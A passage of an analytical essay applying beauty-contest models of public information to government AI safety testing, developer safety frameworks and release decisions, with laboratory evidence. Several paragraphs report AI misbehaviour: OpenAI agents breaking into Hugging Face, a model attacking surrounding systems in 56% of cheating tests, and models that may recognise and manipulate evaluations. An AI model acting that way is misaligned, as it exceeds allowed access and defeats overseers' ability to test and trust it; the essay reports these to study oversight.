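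For the harmful signal in the last table, raising α from 0 to 1/8 increases accuracy from 1 to 1.125. By itself, this would cut the loss (the average squared miss) from 1 to 0.89. But commonality also rises from 0 to 1/9, which in equilibrium at r = 3/4 multiplies the loss by 1.5, bringing it to 1.33. If α rises to 1 instead, accuracy doubles, which by itself would halve the loss. Commonality rises to 1/2 and multiplies the loss by 1.36, bringing it to 0.68. The signal now helps because the gain in accuracy outweighs the effect of the extra commonality.

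If a group would choose the best actions when fully informed, more accuracy can't hurt it, so public information can do harm only through commonality. When actors want to match each other, this harm can occur only if r is above r*.

### Groups in which every signal helps

If r equals r* and people would act correctly under full information, better information of either kind always raises welfare. Angeletos and Pavan explain that this is because the equilibrium is then what a planner would choose. A planner who receives a better signal could always add noise to recreate the old one, so the better signal can't make the group worse off.

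Their example is a market in which many small producers decide how much to make before they know demand. The producers' actions are substitutes, so each relies more on its private evidence, and output varies considerably from one producer to the next. A planner who could not pass evidence between producers would choose the same variation, even though it looks wasteful.

A group of this kind can also strongly want to agree. An extra unit of public precision is then worth 1/(1 − r) times as much as an extra unit of private precision, or four times as much at r = 3/4. The coordination motive, which can make public information harmful in Morris and Shin's model, makes that information especially valuable here because the group as a whole shares the motive.

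### Groups that agree too much or too little

Morris and Shin's beauty contest is the standard case of too much coordination, with r above 0 and r* equal to 0. Angeletos and Pavan warn against concluding from it that public information is dangerous wherever a market failure gives people a reason to match each other. The model in Hellwig (2005), *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures*, shows why. Firms with some market power set their prices before they know how much money is circulating. Each wants its price to be close to the others', so they give a public announcement more weight than its precision justifies. Noise in the announcement can then make total output less stable.

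But public announcements also bring the firms' prices closer together, which helps because price differences that reflect only the firms' private errors lead buyers to choose the wrong mix of goods. Hellwig proves that this benefit always exceeds any harm from instability. Although the firms already give the announcement more weight than it deserves as evidence, a planner would have them give it still more. When a firm acts on its private signal, other firms find it harder to predict its price, and therefore the demand for their own goods, but the firm itself isn't harmed by that uncertainty.

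In Hellwig's model, private rather than public information can do harm. A firm with a very poor private signal mostly ignores it. If the signal gets somewhat better, the firm starts to act on it, and prices can spread further apart.

Investment with spillovers is another case of too little coordination. In Angeletos and Pavan's version, the return on each unit a firm invests is (1 − s)θ plus s times the average investment of all firms, where s is between 0 and 1/2. The cost is half the square of the amount invested. The firms' coordination motive r is s, but r* is 2s, because each firm ignores how its investment benefits the others. If s is 0.3, firms that knew θ would invest θ, while 1.75θ would be best for the group. Public news makes total investment swing more, but the swings are not excessive for the group, and more precise public information always raises welfare.

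### When even the full truth does harm

Angeletos and Pavan's remaining class consists of groups whose members would make choices that are bad for the group even if they knew everything. Suppose each unit of investment does damage worth 8 to the group, and news arrives that the private return on each unit has risen by 10. Investing costs a firm half the square of its investment, so each firm invests 10 more units and expects to gain 100 − 50 = 50. But because all the firms do this, each suffers damage of 80 and ends up 30 worse off than if nobody had heard the news. The best response would have been for each firm to invest only 2 more units, for a net gain of 2.

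The news in this example can do harm even if it is perfectly accurate and no firm wants to match the others, since r and r* are both zero. Telling each firm privately would do as much harm as a public announcement. The remedy would be to make the firms pay for the damage, and the same information would then help.

In the model, information lowers welfare when the damage is more than half the private return. With less damage, firms still invest too much, but information makes them better off. If several things are uncertain, news about one may help while news about another does harm. Angeletos and Pavan suggest that central banks could have reason to be vague about shocks that push the economy away from its best level, such as changes in firms' markups.

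Kohlhas (2022), in *Learning by Sharing*, disputes this for central banks. In a detailed model of the economy, households and firms learn from the bank's releases, while the bank learns from the prices firms set. The releases help private knowledge reach the bank, and need not do harm even when they concern such shocks. This also bears on the worry in Morris, Shin and Tong's reply that the more successfully a central bank shapes what markets believe, the more the information it gets from markets will only repeat its own views.

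Angeletos and Pavan identify the classes of games in which more information can do harm, but for the distorted class they don't establish exactly when it does. Ui and Yoshizawa (2013), in *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, derive exact conditions for a wide family of games with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed signals. They sort these games into eight types, ranging from those where more public or private information always helps to those where it always hurts. The beauty contest belongs to the type in which only public information can do harm.

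In two applications, Angeletos and Pavan concluded that better private information always raises total profits when many firms compete, whether the firms choose quantities or prices. Ui and Yoshizawa found errors in both applications and showed that better private information can lower total profits in either case.

Ui and Yoshizawa's model also allows a small number of players, where most others assume infinitely many, and the number can change whether information is beneficial. When two firms with the same product compete by choosing how much to make, both public and private information always raise their expected profits. With three firms, public information can lower profits, and with four or more, private information can too. The effect also depends on what people are uncertain about. When they contribute to a public good, more information always raises welfare if they are unsure how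 productive their contributions will be, but always lowers it if they are unsure what the contributions will cost.

### An authority that can act as well as inform

The publisher in all these models can only release information. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) also let it shift the target itself, as a central bank does when it changes interest rates to offset a fall in demand. They conclude that such an authority should never disclose its information, which is a much stronger claim than any Morris and Shin made.

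In their version of the beauty contest, each actor wants its choice to be close both to θ + g, where g is the authority's adjustment, and to the other actors' choices. The authority sees its own noisy signal of θ and sets g to offset a fixed fraction of that signal. The actors know the fraction but don't see g before choosing. The table applies their formulas to the variances from the five-developer example, 30 for the authority and 60 for each actor, with r = 3/4.

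| What the authority does | Average squared miss |
| --- | --- |
| Neither acts nor publishes | 60 |
| Publishes its signal, whether or not it also acts | 24.4 |
| Offsets its signal in full and publishes nothing | 30 |
| Offsets two-thirds of its signal and publishes nothing | 20 |

If the authority publishes its signal, its action achieves nothing, because the actors can work out g and adjust to it. They then overweight the signal as usual. If it publishes nothing and offsets the signal in full, the actors expect it to have solved the problem and ignore their own evidence. If it instead offsets two-thirds of the signal, still without publishing, they give their private signals a weight of one-third. The action and the responses together then use all the evidence in the ideal proportions. The loss is 20, which is the lowest possible with these signals, and any disclosure raises it.

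James and Lawler get the same answer with a payoff for which r* is above r. In this case, public information would always help if the authority could not act, but when it can act, disclosing none is best. So their result depends only on people using information inefficiently, not on their wanting to agree too much.

Kohlhas (2017), in *An Informational Rationale for Action over Disclosure*, argues that James and Lawler emphasize the wrong point. An authority that can only communicate can also reduce the weight people give its signal, by adding noise. In the example, raising the signal's variance from 30 to 120 would lead the actors to give it the ideal weight of two-thirds, but the added noise would bring the loss back to 60. An action lets the authority choose how much influence its information has without making the information less precise.

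The result depends on several strong assumptions. The authority must commit to its rule in advance, since James and Lawler find no definite solution if it decides case by case. It must also be able to act at no cost and be the only source of public information. James and Lawler, citing Svensson, admit that this last assumption is unrealistic.

Another assumption is that people choose before they can see the policymaker's action. *How Much Information Should Interest Rate-Setting Central Banks Reveal* drops this assumption because markets can see the interest rate and draw conclusions from it. In that model, full transparency is often best, and setting the rate without further communication never is. Kohlhas replies that action can remain the better tool even when people see today's rate, because their choices also depend on the policy they expect later. The published version of Kohlhas's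 paper (2020) gives conditions under which acting alone is best and others under which disclosure alone is best. The general case for silence is therefore weaker than James and Lawler's model suggests.

The case is weaker still for an agency that tests AI models. The agency would need a way to reduce the danger itself, such as quietly strengthening the networks a model might attack, and would have to follow a fixed rule that the developers knew. It could not block a release without the developer noticing. It also would not be the only public source, since outside researchers and other governments publish findings about the same models.

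## Does the model describe AI developers deciding on a release?

The model only partly describes AI developers. They take account of each other when they set safeguards, and a published government finding is a public signal. But developers gain by releasing first, governments keep many findings confidential, and for some risks a developer knows much more about its own AI system than any outside tester.

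### What a verdict on one model tells the makers of another

Morris and Shin's actors all want to know the same number, θ, whereas each AI developer wants to know how dangerous its own model is. These dangers are only partly the same. The common part is how much damage someone could do with a model that can break into a company network unaided. Whether a particular model has that ability and how well its safeguards hold are specific to that model.

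Both parts appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint publication by the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI. They had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to get through. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. These figures concern only Kimi K3, but the testers also explain that a model that can finish the attack can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, though the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A developer whose own model finishes in, for example, seven of ten attempts can use that explanation too.

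Differences between models make the government's score noisier for everyone except the developer whose model was tested. In the five-developer example, the government's errors had a variance of 30 and each developer's own errors a variance of 60. Suppose the specific part of each model's danger has a variance of 45. As evidence about Developer B's model, the government's score for Developer A's model then has an error variance of 30 + 45 + 45 = 120, because the specific parts of both models' danger add to the error. The score is twice as precise about A's model as A's own tests are, but only half as precise about B's model as B's own tests are.

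The evidence justifies B giving this score a weight of one-third. But if B wants to match the other developers, it has to guess choices that depend on the common part, and its own tests are a poor guide to those choices. In a large group with r = 3/4, solving for the equilibrium as before gives the score a weight of 0.76. The average squared miss is then 72, compared with 60 if the government had published nothing. If all the models were equally dangerous, a score with the same error variance of 120 would have done neither good nor harm. So a verdict's limited relevance doesn't keep developers who want to match each other from relying on it too much, and may make the problem worse.

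Differences between AI models also make agreement among developers less valuable to society, because a weak model doesn't need the safeguards a strong one does. This lowers r*, the socially optimal degree of coordination.

### A yes-or-no choice by a handful of companies

Actors in the model choose a number, which can represent a release date, the strength of the safeguards or the range of customers who get access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made several choices of this kind about an upcoming model called Astra. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but early tests suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and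 extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking skills at launch.

The release itself is still a yes-or-no choice, so extra weight on the government's score matters only if it moves a developer's estimate across its release threshold. The table shows the same five developers as before. Each releases if its estimate of the danger is below 55. The true danger is 60, so none of them should release.

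| Government's score | Releases with a weight of two-thirds on the score | Releases with a weight of nine-tenths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 3 | 5 |
| 58 | 1 | 0 |
| 62 | 0 | 0 |

Overweighting changes nothing when the score is far from the threshold. At a score of 50, it leads Developers D and E to release models they would otherwise have held back, but at 58 it stops Developer A from making a mistake. The smooth loss in Morris and Shin's model doesn't capture these differences. Overweighting reliably leads the companies here to make the same decision.

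The number of developers also matters under Morris and Shin's payoff, which depends on how a developer's mismatch with the others compares with the average mismatch. When one of five developers moves closer to the rest, it also lowers that average, so it gains less than one actor among thousands would. With five developers, a coordination motive of 0.75 produces the same behaviour as a motive of 0.59 in a large group, and the weight on the government's score is 0.83 instead of 0.89. If each developer instead wants to match the average of the other four, the number of developers makes no difference and the weight stays at 0.89.

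### Do developers try to match each other?

The best written evidence that developers take each other's decisions into account is in the safety frameworks of the three leading American developers. In these documents, each company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All three tie their own safeguards to what competitors do.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Even without invoking this clause, OpenAI's safety group considers the risk that rivals' models already pose when it decides whether a new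 model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 that it would keep using the *Preparedness Framework*, and in August it announced a revision.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar rule for models that people could misuse. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if models of similar ability are already public and have few safeguards. Google may also accept its protection against model theft if it is at least as good as the protection similar models get.

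Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, which on paper set r to zero. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

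Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains commitments for different competitive situations, mostly about models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will meet or exceed theirs, and delay if it has to. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to catch up but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic says it may also pause in other situations. If it relies heavily on the argument that others' models are dangerous anyway, its board and an oversight trust must approve the decision.

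These clauses show that r is above zero but give little evidence of its size. They also differ from the model in a way that weakens the case for overweighting. In the beauty contest, actors choose at the same time and need the public signal to guess what the others will do, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted and OpenAI has confirmed it. A developer that can observe its rivals' safeguards has less need of a government score to predict them. Anthropic's clauses involve more guessing because they also cover models that competitors "will soon" develop.

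The law can give developers another reason to match their rivals. In American negligence cases, a company can defend itself by showing that it followed industry custom. The defence isn't conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although few tugboats carried them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. That rule gives a developer a reason to copy a rival's safeguards only if they are stronger than its own.

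The similarity of developers' safety frameworks is weak evidence of a coordination motive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks and finds common components, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework, and laws in California, New York and the EU later built on such frameworks. But companies facing the same problem, or subject to the same laws, would write similar frameworks even if they did not care what the others did.

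OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that a developer can act on its own evidence even when doing so slows its work. On August 7, OpenAI said that after internal evaluations it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, and it slowed the model's development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It did not make the slowdown conditional on its rivals doing the same. This is a single case, though, and it came just after a serious incident, when the company had other reasons to be careful.

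### The advantage of releasing first

A release also earns more when rivals hold back. If four developers delay, the fifth has the newest model on the market and can win their customers. This makes release decisions strategic substitutes, so developers should lean towards their own evidence. If each developer moves half a point away from the others for every point the others move (ρ = 1/2), the government's score gets 57% of the weight in the five-developer example instead of the justified 67%.

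Competition can also make timing a strategic complement, since a developer that expects its rivals to release next month may hurry to release this month. The two forces could apply to different parts of the same decision, with developers matching each other's safeguards while trying to be the only one offering a new product. Nobody appears to have estimated which force is stronger, so even the sign of the coordination motive is uncertain for the release decision. For safeguards, the competitor clauses make a positive r more likely.

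r* depends on whether society benefits when developers agree. Google argues that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. If so, developers resemble the investing firms in Angeletos and Pavan's example, where r* is higher than r. A common assessment would then help by leading developers to raise their safeguards together.

But the benefit Google describes comes from everyone being protected, and five developers who all drop the same safeguard agree perfectly without providing that protection. If a shared mistake does more damage than the same number of separate ones, r* could even be negative. So the clauses that support a positive r don't settle whether r exceeds r*, the condition under which developers rely too much on a common assessment.

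### Who sees the result?

Much government testing produces private signals. For example, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety*, a 2025 repost of a company statement, reports that the American centre found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. An attack using them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The public heard about this later, so when OpenAI had to act, its rivals could not use the finding to predict what it would do. In the model, such a finding raises the precision of one developer's private signal, which can only help.

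Confidential results can still act partly like a public signal. Suppose the government tests every developer's model on one classified benchmark and tells each company only its own result. If the benchmark misses a way of attacking networks, all the scores will be too low, so their errors are correlated. Each developer also knows that the others took the same test, so its own score is evidence about the others' scores.

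The published evaluations of Chinese models are much closer to the economists' public signal, because any developer can read them and knows that its competitors can too. The American centre issued all of them under its old name, CAISI. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, appeared on July 8, 2026. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on July 23, four days before the planned release of that model's weights, the files that let anyone run it.

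The reports include useful warnings about noise in their results. The testers called the Kimi K3 results preliminary and based the model's overall hacking score on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. One success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The error bars don't capture all of the noise. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment put the same model at 24% on the same benchmark, and UK AISI and CAISI didn't explain the difference.

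On some points, readers can compare a second source. AISI, the British institute, has also published its own hacking results for GLM-5.2. The public evidence on such a model consists of a few assessments rather than one, though they may share flaws.

These reports may affect an American developer's release decision through the competitor clauses, even though they don't assess whether its next model is safe. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's safety group is supposed to consider public evidence about the safeguards on rivals' models, and Google's rule includes the same factor. A government report that a foreign model is both capable and poorly protected could therefore lead both companies to lower their own safety requirements, and an error in the report would affect both decisions. Kimi K3 was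 a weak case for this because the testers put it well below the best American models. A Chinese model at their level would be a more serious test.

### Does the government know more than the developers?

Svensson's defence of openness relied on central banks knowing at least as much as any private forecaster. If the government's tests are half as precise as a developer's, publishing the result does net harm in the basic model when r exceeds 0.75. The threshold falls to 0.6 if they are one-fifth as precise.

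A central bank and a private forecaster study the same economy, mostly from the same statistics, whereas an AI developer owns the model the government wants to assess. The developer can test the model throughout training, while government testers get limited time with a nearly finished version. But the government can compare several companies' models and may have classified information about attackers and weapons, so which of them has better evidence probably depends on the risk.

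| Risk | Government's main advantages | Developer's main advantages | Who probably knows more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | Classified knowledge of attacks and defences, secret test questions | Unrestricted versions of the model, long access | Developer about its model's abilities, government about the danger they pose |
| Biological weapons | Classified knowledge, specialists in weapons | Long access, a wider range of tests | Unclear |
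| Misalignment | Independence | Records of training and internal use | Developer |

The last column is a judgement, since no one has published estimates of α and β for these tests.

For hacking, the published methods favour the developer on what a model can do. CAISI tested American models through cloud services, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off but the models' own trained refusals still in place. OpenAI's framework calls for a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and for the best available tools around it. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on what users may achieve. (CAISI ran the American models only for comparison with a Chinese one, and government testers may get better access before a release.)

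The Astra tests show how much further a developer can go than a public benchmark. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 newer flaws. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws on that version. OpenAI's experts also tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. A government laboratory that ran only the public benchmark would have missed most of this.

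But a government can keep test questions secret from every developer. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On its own unpublished software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below even the older Opus 4.6. The National Security Agency should also know more than a developer about how real networks defend themselves, and this part of the danger is common to all developers. A score that combined this knowledge with good access could well be more precise than any one company's, and so fall outside the range where a public signal does net harm.

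The comparison is harder for biological weapons. CAISI's private biology benchmark measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. OpenAI tests whether a model helps at five stages, from conceiving a weapon to releasing it, and its framework allows for laboratory studies by outsiders. According to OpenAI's 2025 statement, British testers had been trying every week since May of that year to get past its biological safeguards, using tools that the public doesn't have.

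Classified knowledge may matter more here than access. OpenAI writes that no one can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Biology depends less on secret information and rare materials, so the government's advantage there is probably smaller. That advantage could still be large for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic's threshold for these is whether a model can replace specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and governments are well placed to know what such people can do.

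Outside testers have the least evidence about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, because the best evidence comes from how a model behaves during training and in use inside the company. OpenAI monitors its most capable models, starting with detectors that run on all the text they produce. This monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. To see whether its models would cheat, OpenAI gave them very hard hacking tasks with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development work. On the related question of whether AI is speeding up AI research, Google uses its own progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect outsiders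 to put much more effort into such research than it does.

A government verdict on misalignment could therefore be much less precise than the developer's own evidence, and in that case the model predicts harm if r is high. However, greater access doesn't remove errors that all testers share. Anthropic warns that AI models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If an AI model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the developer and the government may both be too confident. An imprecise government test could then be worth having if it fails in a different way from the developer's tests, as in Morris, Shin and Tong's example of a flawed conventional wisdom.

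The comparison with central banks thus works best for the danger of hacking skills in general, and worst for misalignment. As far as outsiders know, the American scheme covers only hacking, so it doesn't yet provide the kind of common assessment most likely to do harm.

### Obeying a verdict without believing it

So far a verdict has influenced developers because it is evidence about the danger or about what others will do. A government can also punish developers who ignore a verdict, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026.

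On June 12, ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's new models. Anthropic restored the two withdrawn models on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

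Commentators disagree about how much the withdrawal revealed about Fable's danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the administration's action to security fears and calls the supposedly voluntary scheme an involuntary system of approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials probably weren't very alarmed and were continuing a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. If so, the withdrawal was poor evidence about the model, though rivals could still learn from it what the government was prepared to do.

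Fear of punishment can look exactly like overweighting. Suppose a developer doesn't care what its rivals do, but puts a weight s on staying close to the government's score y. Its best choice is

a_i = (1 − s)E_i[θ] + sy

With the precisions from the five-developer example and s = 1/2, the total weight on the score is 0.83. In Morris and Shin's model, a coordination motive of 0.6 gives the same weight. An outsider who saw only the developers' decisions could not tell whether fear or the coordination motive was behind them, but the remedies differ. If the government told each developer its result in confidence, the score would become a worse guide to what rivals will do. This would not reduce the fear, because the government would still know what it had told each company.

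Fear also pushes developers mainly towards holding models back. A developer risks an export ban if it releases a model after an unfavourable verdict, but it can withhold a model after a favourable one without breaking a rule or defying anyone. Fear can therefore explain why companies withdraw or restrict models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June, but not why Developer E would release a model that its own tests rated at 70. For that, E would have to trust the score too much, want to match its rivals, or expect the verdict to protect it from blame.

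The Astra delay doesn't show which of these motives would be stronger. OpenAI acted on its own tests and, according to a White House official quoted by Axios, informed the administration voluntarily, so it had no favourable government assessment to weigh against its own evidence.

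## Do people in experiments overweight public signals?

In most laboratory tests, people who are paid to match each other give a public signal more weight than the evidence justifies. When the public and private signals are equally precise, the excess weight ranges from about a third of what Morris and Shin's model predicts to nearly all of it. When the public signal is much less precise than the private ones, people can overweight it by more than the model predicts, partly because they misjudge how imprecise it is.

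### Equally precise signals

In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) had 288 people, mainly students in Strasbourg, play a two-person version of the beauty contest. In each round, a computer paired the players at random and drew a number between 50 and 450, which they had to guess. Each player saw a private hint and a hint shared with the partner, and knew which was which. Both hints were within 10 of the number, and every error in that range was equally likely, so the best estimate of the number gave each hint half the weight.

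With r = 1/2, a player earned 200 points minus the squared distances of their choice from the truth and from their partner's choice. Cornand and Heinemann varied r by changing how much each distance counted. After every round, players learned the truth, their partner's choice and their own payoff. They earned about €24 on average for a session of around 90 minutes.

The table shows the weight on the shared hint in the second half of the rounds, including later sessions with r = 3/4. The figures come from *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015).

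| Coordination motive (r) | Weight the evidence justifies | Observed weight | Weight in equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1 |

When only the truth counted, the players weighed the hints almost perfectly. As r rose, they shifted weight towards the shared hint, but by less than the model predicts. Even at r = 1, where the truth didn't affect earnings and two players would have earned the maximum by both choosing the shared hint, they kept about a quarter of the weight on their private hints.

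At r = 1/4 and r = 1/2, the players showed no trend towards equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds. Earlier play did make some difference. All the players at r = 1/2 had first played ten rounds of the pure matching game (r = 1). Those who had seen both hints in that game started with an average weight of 0.59 on the shared hint, against 0.52 for those who had seen only one.

### How many steps ahead people think

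Cornand and Heinemann explain the shortfall by limited levels of reasoning, which economists call level-k reasoning. A level-1 player ignores the other players and acts on its own best estimate of the truth. A level-2 player gives the best response to level-1 players, a level-3 player to level-2 players, and so on. Equilibrium corresponds to infinitely many levels.

Take r = 3/4 and two equally precise signals. A level-1 player gives the public signal a weight of 1/2. A level-2 player expects its partner to do this, and has to predict the result. Half of the partner's choice is the public signal itself. The other half is the partner's private signal, which the level-2 player can't see and replaces with its own estimate of the truth, and that estimate is again half public signal. The predicted choice therefore has a weight of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 on the public signal. The level-2 player puts a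 quarter of its effort into matching the truth and three quarters into matching the partner, so its total weight on the public signal is

1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.69

Repeating the calculation gives 0.76 for level 3 and 0.78 for level 4, and the values approach 0.80 at higher levels. The observed 0.66 is closest to level 2. At lower values of r, the players fell between levels 1 and 2.

Players also underestimated how much a public signal reveals about what others believe, a simpler mistake that the published version of the 2010 paper (2013) stresses in its abstract. In some sessions, players had to guess their partner's estimate of the truth. The right answer gives one's own private hint a weight of 1/4. Players who answered early in the session gave it 0.43, and those who answered at the end gave it 0.28. But Cornand and Heinemann calculate that this mistake is too small to explain the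 whole gap.

Level 2 describes the average player better than it describes individual players. At r = 3/4, only about 8% of players used the level-2 weight, while 22% used the level-1 weight. About a quarter put more weight on the public signal than equilibrium predicts, and half of that group ignored their private hints altogether.

### Does shallow reasoning make public signals safe?

The experiment didn't measure whether the public hint left anyone worse off. Cornand and Heinemann left out the L̄ term that makes agreement worthless to the group, because they thought the full task would be too demanding for participants. They instead based their conclusions about welfare on calculations that put level-2 players into Morris and Shin's original model.

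The result is reassuring because a level-2 player never gives the public signal enough weight to make it worse than no signal. If p is the justified weight, the signal becomes worse than none above 2p, and the player's weight, p(1 + r(1 − p)), is always less than that. The next table uses the basic model's most harmful signal at r = 3/4, with α = 1/8 and β = 1. Without the public signal, the average squared miss would be 1.

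| Level of reasoning | Weight on public signal | Average squared miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1.11 |
| Infinite (equilibrium) | 0.33 | 1.33 |

A level-2 group does better with this signal than without it, and a level-3 group does slightly worse. Cornand and Heinemann also prove that every improvement in the public signal helps a level-2 group. This is because a level-2 player allows for the others having seen the public signal, but not for their overweighting it. From level 3 on, players give the signal more weight because they expect others to overweight it. Even at level 3, publication does net harm only if each private signal is at least 1.6 times as precise as the public one, and at r = 3/4 it must be about 4.7 times as precise. In equilibrium, twice as precise is enough at r = 3/4.

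They conclude that, with the behaviour seen in experiments, a public signal more precise than the private ones can't reduce welfare. Svensson had already shown this for perfectly rational players in the basic model. Limited reasoning adds some protection against public signals that are less precise than private ones.

Cornand and Heinemann find that an authority whose own instruments can replace private action, as in James and Lawler's model, should disclose nothing even when people are level-2 players.

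They find that if the group does benefit from agreement, level-2 players rely too much on their private signals, and more precise private signals can make them agree less. With r = 0.9 and a public signal of precision 1, raising the precision of each private signal from 1 to 2 increases the group's loss from about 0.20 to 0.24.

The reassuring result is more fragile than it looks, because real groups mix people who reason differently. Cornand and Heinemann estimated this mix in each of their treatments and found that better public information would still raise welfare, mainly because of players whose weights fit no level of reasoning. Some of these players ignored their private signals, and someone who just copies the public signal always gains when it improves. Without the players who fit no level, better public information lowered welfare when r was above 0.75 and private signals were more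 than 20 times as precise as the public one. Cornand and Heinemann also warn that if everyone reasons at least at level 1, even a small share of fully rational players could make public information harmful.

### Very good and very bad public signals

All of this assumes that people know how good each signal is. In Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, participants often misjudged it. The 108 participants, mainly students in Lyon, played in groups of six. Private hints were always within 10 of the truth, while the shared hint was within 5, 10 or 20, depending on the stage. The instructions gave these ranges. In each round, participants first estimated the truth and then chose an action in the beauty contest, with r = 0.85 in two thirds of the groups and r = 0.5 in the rest.

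| | Shared hint within 5 | Shared hint within 10 | Shared hint within 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate: weight the evidence justifies | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Estimate: observed weight | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Action at r = 0.5: equilibrium weight | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Action at r = 0.5: observed weight | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Action at r = 0.85: equilibrium weight | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
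| Action at r = 0.85: observed weight | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

(The justified weights are averages. Because the errors have hard limits, the best weight depends on how far apart the two hints are.)

Participants gave the poor shared hint four times the weight it deserved, even when they were only estimating the truth. Wanting to match the others increased that weight further. A model in which people reason through a few steps fits their actions quite well, provided the first step is each person's own mistaken estimate rather than the correct one.

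These weights are large enough to do harm. If everyone had used the average weight in every round, the average squared miss with the poor public hint would have been about 40 at r = 0.5 and 55 at r = 0.85, compared with 33 if everyone had used only private hints. Baeriswyl and Cornand don't calculate welfare, but they conclude that their results revive the worry about publishing poor information, and suggest that it may be better not to disclose it at all. When the public signal is very precise, the two errors partly cancel out, because people trust it too little but the wish to match others pushes them back towards it.

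The paper's title emphasizes precision. Narrowing the shared hint from within 20 to within 5 raised its weight in people's actions by about a quarter, while raising r from 0.5 to 0.85 added only about a tenth. But that ranking depends on the ranges chosen. At r = 0.85, the gap between what people estimated and what they did was also about a quarter for the two less precise hints. A sounder conclusion is that misjudging precision can do as much damage as the coordination motive, and would do some damage even if nobody cared about matching.

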